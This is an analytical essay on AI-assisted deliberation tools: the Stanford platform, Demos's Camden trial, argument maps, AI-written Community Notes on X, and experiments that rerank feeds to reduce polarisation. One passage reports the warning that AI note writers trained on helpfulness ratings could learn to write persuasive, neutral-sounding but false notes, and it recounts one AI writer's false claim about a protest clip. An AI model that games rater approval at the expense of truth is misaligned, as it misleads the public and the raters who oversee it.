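Good arguments do little for a discussion if one person does all the talking. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs spoken video discussions, ideally for 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator in each group. Its designers built it for Deliberative Polling, a method political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, let them discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again, without ever asking them to agree.

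*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform for online deliberation. Someone who wants to speak clicks a button, joins a queue that everyone can see and gets 45 seconds. Another button allows a 15-second interruption. Anyone silent for about three minutes gets a private on-screen nudge. Any member can call a vote on moving to the next topic, and the software moves the group on anyway once it has used 120% of the time allotted to the current one.

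AI plays a fairly small part in this. It transcribes speech, flags possible abuse for human supervisors and tracks which arguments from the briefing material the group has neglected, so that a nudge can mention one. The designers chose not to have the software correct false statements, just as they instruct human moderators not to. If the vaccine dispute moved to this platform, a parent could repeat the claim about autism, and the only correction would come from other parents or from the arguments on the screen. Whoever writes the briefing therefore has a lot of influence.

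*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compared a Japanese event on the platform with an earlier in-person one on a similar topic. The platform did about as well, and preliminary evidence suggested that men and women took part more equally. But the events involved different people at different times, so other differences between them could have hidden an advantage of human moderators.

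A later trial in Finland addressed this problem by randomly assigning participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted similarly in all three conditions, and that an audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar findings. According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, almost all the Finnish participants considered the event a success, and the automated version cost considerably less.

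This is good evidence that software can replace the moderator without much effect on how far opinions move. It doesn't show that opinions became better founded in any of the three conditions. Satisfaction isn't evidence of that either, since people may enjoy a discussion that leaves them misinformed.

### What people supplied in Camden

A British trial shows in more detail what discussions may lose without a facilitator. The think tank Demos runs the €1 million trial, called Waves, with local councils and other partners, and describes its first stages in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. In Camden, a London borough, over 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed care and support. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, reflecting the borough's population, for three online sessions. Trained facilitators led some of the small-group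 discussions. Residents largely ran the others themselves, with on-screen prompts for people who hadn't spoken.

At first, some of the groups without a facilitator sat in silence. They improved with practice, and changing the groups' members brought in new ideas. Between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions. Yet the organisers noticed many silences, and one resident said that two others had hardly spoken, apparently because they were nervous. People can have an opportunity to speak and be too nervous to use it, so the survey is a weaker measure of equal participation than a record of who spoke would be.

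Several residents found the discussions without a facilitator too long, although they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. The Demos author, who also facilitates, says that conversations rarely run out so quickly when a trained person prompts the group and draws in quieter members. A good facilitator can probably tell whether people are silent because they are nervous or because they are bored, which a timer can't do.

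Seeing one another also mattered. Some of the discussions were audio only, which didn't seem to make shy people much more willing to speak. Several residents said they would have preferred to see each other. Starting with video helped them remember and relate to people they later only heard. Similarly, Gelauff and colleagues write that people at in-person events get to know each other over coffee and meals in ways that the Stanford designers have not managed to reproduce online.

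These observations come from an organiser and a small group, so they can't show how much each element contributed. An experiment by Nesta, a British innovation agency, suggests that the loss from meeting online may be modest. People enjoyed meeting in person about half a point more, a difference Nesta thinks will rarely justify the extra cost. It still sees good reasons to meet in person when a subject is sensitive or when organisers need to build trust with participants, and both apply to the vaccine dispute.

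### Mapping the arguments

Even a lively meeting can leave little record of people's arguments except a recording that nobody plays. An argument map is a diagram that links each claim to the claims that support or oppose it. On Kialo, a debating website, people build these maps themselves as trees of pros and cons.

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) presents BCause, which uses AI to turn a meeting transcript into a map that people can continue to discuss online. Suppose the school board held its public meeting. The map might start with the claim that the district should keep the vaccine rule. Below it, "the rule protects classmates who can't have the vaccine" would appear as support, and "the exemption is too narrow" as an objection. The father's account of his daughter's reaction might sit under that objection as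 evidence, and a doctor who missed the meeting could respond to it a week later.

A map shows people's reasons, which the voting groups in Polis don't, and it doesn't need anyone to agree, as a statement from the Habermas Machine does. Repeating an argument gives it less influence, since it can appear once on the map even if 50 parents made it. A parent could also see which objections nobody has answered, which are hard to find among the forum's 300 comments. AI can also encourage replies more directly. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes an addition to the participation platform adhocracy+ that recommends comments to people based on which side they are on, so that they respond to each other more.

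The case for BCause rests partly on what practitioners want. De Liddo and colleagues held five workshops with 35 people from charities, advocacy groups and civic organisations. The participants had trouble including under-represented people, building a shared understanding, showing how discussions led to outcomes, and fitting larger-scale deliberation into their existing tools. A map could help with building a shared understanding and showing how discussions led to outcomes, because officials could trace a recommendation back to the arguments for it. But the workshops are only evidence of a need, and a tool that meets it may still not improve anyone's judgment.

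Making the map also involves judging whether a sarcastic remark is an argument and whether two objections are the same. The software could easily leave out the father's question about the swimming team, just as coders using the Discourse Quality Index would skip it. A board that read only the map would then miss the one question it could have answered that evening. People who spoke at the meeting should be able to correct the map before officials rely on it, and the transcript should stay attached.

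## Can AI write fact-checks that a crowd then judges?

Most of the discussion tools leave it to participants to correct false claims, and the Stanford platform does so by design. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers propose public corrections to misleading posts in short, sourced comments called Community Notes. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post only once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 a program run by X's owner was writing about half of the notes that readers saw.

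### From proposal to display

X started Community Notes as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and began showing approved notes under posts in November 2022, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank. TikTok, YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have since introduced or tested their own versions.

Suppose a post on X claims that the school district in the vaccine dispute now forces every pupil to get the measles vaccine. Any user can ask for a note. Contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes well. One of them might propose a note saying that the rule covers only children who join sports teams, with a link to the district's policy. At first only contributors can see the note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can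 also tick reasons such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed".

If the algorithm classifies a note as helpful, X shows it to everybody under the post. Notes classified as unhelpful stay hidden, as do undecided notes, which X labels "Needs More Ratings". In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it and about five before X rejects it.

### Approval from both sides

If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could put its own notes under its opponents' posts. X uses a form of bridging instead. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the algorithm, which predicts each rating with this formula:

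predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one rater is. The rater factor places the rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor shows which end of the scale the note appeals to. Their product is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The algorithm has no data on how raters vote in elections. It finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, and the resulting rater factors line up closely with political leaning, with the left below zero and the right above.

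The note intercept is the part of a note's approval that remains after accounting for how generous its raters are and whether they share its viewpoint. A high intercept therefore signals that raters with different viewpoints approve of the note.

A simplified case shows how this differs from counting votes. The overall mean and the rater intercepts are zero, people can give any score from 0 to 1, and there is no regularisation, a penalty that keeps the real algorithm's estimates small. Eight raters lean right (factor +1) and two lean left (factor −1). Two proposed notes explain that the vaccine rule covers only sports teams, but Note A adds that the rule still tramples on parents' rights. Note A gets a 1 from every right-leaning rater and a 0 from every left-leaning rater. Note B averages 0.7 in both groups.

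| | Right-leaning average | Left-leaning average | Average of all ten | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Note A's intercept plus its factor must equal 1 to match the right-leaning raters, and its intercept minus its factor must equal 0 to match the left-leaning raters, so the intercept and factor are both 0.5. The same calculation gives Note B an intercept of 0.7 and a factor of 0. Note A therefore wins under majority approval, but Note B wins under bridging. If 80 more right-leaning raters gave Note A a 1, its average would rise to about 0.98, but its intercept would stay at 0.5.

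Under its basic rule, X displays a note only if the note's intercept exceeds 0.4 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). Note A would narrowly fail this rule because it is too one-sided.

Bridging gives raters unequal influence. In this example, each left-leaning rater has four times as much influence on the intercept as each right-leaning one. That seems acceptable for a correction, which is of little use if the people who believed the post dismiss it. It would be harder to defend as a way of choosing the vaccine rule itself. Designers can also use bridging to order a feed, where it determines what people see in the first place.

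### Letting AI write but not rate

Li, De and colleagues, who include academics and members of X's Community Notes team, proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. They argued that the public trusts notes because of who rates them, regardless of who writes them. They expected models to work faster and cover far more posts, and people to remain better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at predicting how readers will interpret a post. They also suggested using the ratings to train the models. A program would predict how different kinds of rater would respond to a draft, calculate its likely intercept, and reward the model for raising it.

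X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain how the scheme works. All six work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, which owns X, so they are reporting on their own product.

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can submit a program to write notes, as long as the account isn't already a contributor. Before contributors see any of the program's notes, its 50 most recent ones have to pass three tests. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. Another model scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below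 the 5th percentile. These requirements are low, and none directly checks whether a note is true.

The daily quota is stricter. It depends on a "hit rate", which is the number of displayed notes minus the number of rejected ones, divided by the number of notes with enough ratings to count. A program with 14 displayed and 4 rejected notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may publish 500. Human writers, whom the quota doesn't cover, have on average 10.4% of such notes displayed and 9.0% rejected. A program with the same rates would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could publish only about five notes a day.

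Of 65 accounts that started the entry tests, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote their paper.

### The operators' own figures

The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. It predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, then uses two versions of Grok, the company's language model, to research and draft notes for them. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data. Other models then reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. One of these models compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so that a note can't claim a photo is old unless the source shows the same photo. After publishing a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if the early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three or four.

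Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X displayed, while its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined.

This is an impressive use of volunteers' time, but it doesn't show that the program writes notes four times as well as people do. The program avoids posts that few people will see, because notes on them would never collect ten ratings, and it withdraws failing notes before they use up many ratings. A person who writes about an obscure but harmful rumour will look inefficient by comparison.

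Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposal from a human writer. They infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That is surely true of some contributors, but others may never have come across the post.

### A test from outside the company

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer they had built at MIT. Both had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal, but they ran their own program and analysed public data. The program searched the web and X for evidence, and a language model then decided whether to write a note. It declined to write one for about 36% of the posts, mostly because those posts seemed unlikely to mislead anyone.

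From November 2025 to January 2026, the program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings across the two sets. Left-leaning raters marked the average AI note helpful 80% of the time and the average human note 68% of the time. The figures were 90% and 77% for raters near the centre, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning raters. Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

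Timing seems to explain most of this contradiction. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes had longer to collect ratings, so the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

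A note with few ratings gets a lower score, even when they are all favourable, because of regularisation, which the example above left out. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls every intercept towards zero, and its effect shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Suppose *n* raters all give a note a 1, and the algorithm picks the intercept *i* that minimises *n*(1 − *i*)² + 5*i*², where 5 is a penalty weight made up for this example. The minimum is at *i* = *n*/(*n* + 5). With three raters the intercept is about 0.38, just below the threshold for display, and with 45 raters it is 0.9.

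When Li and Bakker compared notes with similar exposure, the gap in display rates nearly vanished:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Neither of the smaller differences is statistically significant. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had the slightly higher score (0.21 against 0.18).

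The AI's lead in ratings also shrinks when the same person judges both notes. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which someone rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. So this program wrote notes about as well as X's volunteers, or a little better.

R Street Institute's figures look much better for AI. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers choose their posts from those that users have flagged, and unlike Li and Bakker, R Street did not compare AI and human notes on the same posts. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of posts.

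The AI notes' one clear weakness was that raters more often found them unnecessary. Among raters who criticized a note, 36.6% said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker's program often mistook jokes, satire or statements of opinion for factual claims. R Street describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only joking about the character.

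### When people edit the AI's draft

If AI is good at research and people are good at judging what needs correcting, they might write better fact-checks together than in competition. X began trying this in February 2026 with "collaborative notes". Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts.

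The suggestions improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes that were revised more times improved more. Challenges to a draft's main claim were among the most useful suggestions. Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone.

Part of the problem was that collaborative notes had too few raters. The median collaborative note had five, compared with 23 for the median human note. The system also treated each revision as a new note that needed new ratings, and only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. Some contributors objected to using AI at all, and these objections made up 4.8% of the suggestions.

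These notes may also have been on harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note. The low display rate is therefore weak evidence that people and AI write notes badly together. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next, which seems well worth trying before abandoning joint writing.

### Agreement is not truth

The bridging formula has no term for accuracy. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters share a mistake, a note that repeats it can get a high intercept. And if one side rejects a true note, X will probably never show it.

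Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually right. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% of those examined were entirely accurate. That is encouraging for such a disputed subject, but the study predates AI writers. Li and Bakker's evidence on AI notes is less direct. Their program cited sources with somewhat better ratings for factual reporting than human writers did, and critical raters were about as likely to call an AI note incorrect (24.0%) as a human one (22.6%). But raters can miss errors, and a note may misreport a good source.

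*Scaling Human Judgment* warned that models might learn to write notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but false. This is a practical concern for the Community Writer, which relies on models trained to write or select notes that people will find helpful. It is another case of Goodhart's law, with helpfulness as the proxy. The screenshot check guards against one kind of error, but most of the program's filters predict what raters will think.

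The danger depends on how carefully raters check notes. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that false claims that were both plausible and hard to verify received corrective notes at less than half the rate of easily checked ones. Only 1 in 22 posts with these hard-to-verify claims got a helpful note. If raters avoid checking difficult claims, they may also avoid checking difficult notes, especially when a note is fluent and includes several links.

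An incident from October 2025 shows both the value of human rating and a gap in it. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a note in which an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle falsely claimed that a television clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The protest had just taken place. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reports that the same program was by then the most prolific writer in the scheme.

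A displayed note can also appear under a true post. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes on posts whose central claim an independent fact-check had judged accurate. Its classification separates notes that wrongly call the claim false from notes that accept the claim but object to missing context or to what the post implies. Only the first kind is plainly an error, so counting all notes on accurate posts would overstate how often the crowd is wrong.

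Hostile raters are a further risk. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters of 20,000 notes. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm usually failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters were hostile and consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of the helpful notes. A filter that removes unreliable raters caught most of the hostile ones below that level, but above it they shifted the consensus so far that the filter missed them. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, and recruiting 12% of X's raters would be a large operation. An attack on the notes about a single subject would be easier to organise.

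### Notes without a verdict

Most proposed notes never get a decision. R Street found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still undecided when it collected its data. Some had too few raters, and others had plenty of support, but only from one political side. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. The rest had enough ratings to qualify for display, but their raters disagreed, and adding more raters wouldn't necessarily resolve that.

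R Street estimates that X could display 6,193 more AI notes if people rated the 7,040 that had attracted too little attention. That estimate is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that these notes are as good as those that received a verdict. Contributors may have skipped many of them because the post was a joke or few people had seen it.

Delay is just as serious, because most posts get their attention early. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear, then another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. AI can shorten the wait for a draft. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, and the program did not delete its own, the program's note came first 60% of the time. But AI can't make people rate notes faster, and R Street found that AI and human notes both took about six hours to reach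 a verdict.

Notes seem to slow the spread of false posts once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another that estimated an average reduction in spread of 62%. Both studies used notes from before AI writers arrived. An AI note that readers find equally convincing should have a similar effect, but readers might trust it less if they knew an AI wrote it. Truong and colleagues add that researchers disagree about how well notes work in the first hours, when a post spreads fastest. Many users also ask Grok directly for a verdict, and *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts they ask about and those that attract notes.

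### Will the volunteers stay?

More AI notes mean more work for the people who rate them. In R Street's data, AI notes received 1.72 million ratings, and in about 277,000 of these the rater said the note wasn't needed. Miller and colleagues reply that their program saves effort overall, because its notes succeed more often and it deletes the ones that don't. R Street would also let AI models with different political outlooks do some of the rating, with less weight than people. That would speed up rating, but it would weaken the principle that people judge the notes, which was supposed to make AI writing acceptable. A better suggestion, from Li, De and colleagues, is to have one AI attack a note and another defend it while a person decides.

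People may also stop writing notes. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and the number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, as it had in June, then all the other writers together produced about 89% as many as before (0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89). Some of those notes came from other AI programs, so the number written by people would have fallen by more than a tenth.

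This rough arithmetic doesn't show that AI drove anyone away. R Street found that people kept proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, so they may have been writing as much as before but losing the competition for raters. The scheme also had trouble keeping its writers before AI arrived. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of new authors were still active after six months in early 2023, but only 44% in late 2024. Indicator, a news site, reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% as the community shrank in 2025. But writers whose notes never appear have less reason to continue, and competition from AI could put more writers in that position.

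### One owner for the platform and the main writer

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and argued that power over fact-checking was passing from the public to a few people who run bots. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows how much people value them.

Coleman is right that no AI note appears unless human raters approve it. But raters can choose only among the notes they are given, and SpaceXAI now writes the largest share. It also sets the display rule, the entry tests and the quotas. Suppose a popular post made a false claim that flattered the company. If the Community Writer didn't draft a correction, raters would have no note to reject, and few people would notice.

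SpaceXAI's best answer is that it has published the scoring algorithm, the ratings and the Community Writer's code, including the prompts. Outsiders can therefore look for subjects that the program neglects, which they couldn't do with most companies' moderation systems. SpaceXAI also says that the program gets no special access to X and obeys the same quotas as its competitors. But the competition still isn't quite even, because X forbids outside developers to use its content to train a frontier model, while one of the Community Writer's two drafting models is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained for the job.

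Bias in which posts the program declines to write notes on would be hard to prove, because it declines many for good reasons. Anyone else in the scheme can write a missing note, but this safeguard weakens as human writers leave.

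## Can feeds be ranked to reduce hostility without losing users?

A feed's ranking determines whether most people see a post at all, while a Community Note corrects a post after they have found it. Platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement. Several research teams have instead used AI to rank posts by how constructive or hostile they are, to test whether this changes how people feel about their political opponents.

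Their main outcome is affective polarisation, or dislike of the other political side. In surveys, people rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual measure is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party's supporters and the other party's.

### Re-ordering a feed without the platform's help

Platforms rarely let outsiders change their ranking, but a browser extension can do it with only the user's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. When someone opens X in a browser, the extension intercepts the batch of posts X sends and passes the text to the researchers' server. A classifier there scores each post, the server sorts the posts by score, and the extension displays them in the new order.

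The method doesn't work in phone apps. It can push any post down, but it can raise only posts the platform has already picked. If X chose 50 posts because they were likely to attract replies, the extension can raise only the most constructive of those 50. To show anything else, researchers have to collect other posts and insert them.

One widely used classifier is the Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw built it to detect toxic comments and later added attributes that it associates with bridging. It trained a language model on human ratings of comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and the model now scores new text for each attribute. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used it to build two ranking algorithms. One sorts posts by a bridging score *B*, the average of the scores for reasoning, personal stories,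 shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other sorts them by

*B* − ½*P* − ½*T*

where *T* is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. *P*, which the researchers call "persuasion", averages fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation.

Suppose the vaccine dispute has spread to X, and X has picked five posts to show one parent. An engagement formula gives each post 1 point times the predicted probability that the parent will like it, plus 5 points times the predicted probability that they will reply. The formula and the scores are invented.

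| Post | Like | Reply | Engagement | *B* | *P* | *T* | *B* − ½*P* − ½*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Parents who refuse this vaccine are child-killers." | 10% | 12% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| "The board forced this through without a meeting. We should be furious." | 15% | 8% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| "My daughter reacted badly to an injection. Will she lose her place?" | 12% | 5% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
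| "I support the rule, but I see why people wanted a meeting. Would one have helped?" | 8% | 3% | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| A link to the text of the rule | 5% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Engagement ranking shows the posts in the table's order, with the insult at the top. The full formula puts the supporter's question first, then the father's post, the link, the complaint about the board, and the insult. Ranking by *B* alone would put the complaint third, ahead of the link.

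These scores describe how a post is written. Community Notes uses ratings from people who usually disagree, but Perspective has no such ratings, so its scores are only a proxy for approval from both sides. The proxy can fail without anyone noticing at first. Stray and colleagues dropped an attribute called "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length, although it had done about as well as several other attributes on Jigsaw's test data.

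### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition. Researchers submitted ideas for better feeds, a panel of academics judged them, and the organisers tested three winners alongside the two Perspective algorithms:

- **Uprank Bridging** sorts posts and comments by *B* alone.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** sorts them by the full formula.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, helps select them.
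- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a smaller OpenAI model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them drawn from left-leaning sources, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. It matches them to the user's interests and limits them to 15% of the feed.

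The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the algorithms or to a control group that kept the platform's own order. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay, so slower loading can't explain the differences between the groups. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January.

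The polarisation index combined the thermometer ratings with questions about having friends from each party. Across all five algorithms, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group, a very small change that would put roughly 51% of the treated group below the control group's median. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40.

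The table gives the results for each algorithm. Polarisation and reported experiences are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
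| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

All five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely, but the evidence is still thin. The 1.5-degree change is not significant at the 5% level on its own, and the experiment was too small to show that any algorithm worked better than another. People also seemed to feel slightly cooler towards their own party, not just warmer towards the other. Part of the smaller gap may therefore come from people liking their own side less, which few designers would have chosen as a goal.

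The survey on experiences asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. The answers were slightly worse in the treated groups, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that inserted posts may push out posts from accounts people follow.

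They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. But participants became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

### Did the platforms lose anything?

Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive, and conclude that healthier ranking need not conflict with the platforms' business. The changes look larger as percentages of time spent. Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, partly because many didn't use all three. Relative to those averages, the pooled results are a gain of about 11% on X, but losses of about 11% on Reddit and 7% on Facebook, which a company that depends on advertising would not ignore.

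The gain on X shows that a feed built for engagement doesn't always hold people's attention longest. But nobody knows why X differed, and Diverse Approval had the opposite effect there. The pooled times may mostly reflect the two Perspective algorithms, because they almost exactly match those algorithms' combined results, whereas a simple average of the five results for X would show a gain of only 0.13 minutes.

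The experiment measured time on desktop computers, so it can't show whether anyone left a platform. To take part, people had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. Someone who disliked the altered feed could switch to a phone, where the extension didn't change the feed or record what they did. This could hide a loss of interest on the desktop, and it could also hide a benefit, because people kept seeing the ordinary feed on their phones.

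The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Of those, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 responded to the last one. The early losses can't be a reaction to the algorithms, because nobody's feed changed for at least two weeks after they signed up. Later response rates were also similar across the groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But people who keep a research extension for months may be unusually tolerant of changes to their feeds. Also, 62% of the sample identified with or leaned towards the Democrats.

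Google Jigsaw partly funded the two Perspective algorithms, and its staff built the classifiers they use and co-wrote the paper. One of these algorithms is among the two that significantly reduced polarisation. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which made it harder to select flattering results, and several other organisations helped pay for the project. An independent team should still repeat the test before a platform relies on Perspective for this purpose.

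### Ten days of less hostile politics

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that targeted political hostility more directly, with 1,256 US users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to bipartisanship. If the model found at least four, a browser extension moved the post far down the feed for some participants. Others saw extra posts of this kind. The changes lasted a week, after three days with unaltered feeds.

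People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The opposite shifts are good evidence that the posts themselves affected people's feelings. Both estimates are uncertain, though, and the warming could plausibly have been from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

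Stray and colleagues cite this 2.1 alongside their own 1.5 as evidence that the research is starting to replicate. The 2.1 degrees is extra warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a narrower gap between feelings towards the two parties, which can also come from cooling towards one's own. The effects are similar in direction and rough size, but because the measures differ, comparing them can't show which ranking worked better.

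### Why the Meta experiments found nothing

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram. According to Stray and colleagues, the changes included showing posts in chronological order, reducing reshared posts, demoting sources that shared the user's politics and removing political adverts. None of these changes affected polarisation.

Meta's involvement is one possible explanation, since the company helped fund the research and had an interest in the result. But independent researchers got a similar result on X in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, and La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports no significant effect on affective polarisation. However, according to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you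 more right-wing*, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration.

What the researchers changed seems to explain the results better. A chronological feed can contain just as many insults as an algorithmic one, and a post from the other party can be thoughtful or vicious. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that changing which side people hear from often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. This fits most of the evidence, but Add News is harder to explain. It reduced polarisation about as much as the algorithm that targeted hostile posts, though it didn't target them itself. Perhaps the added news meant that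 hostile posts made up less of the feed, or ordinary reporting made the other party look less strange.

### Do small effects add up?

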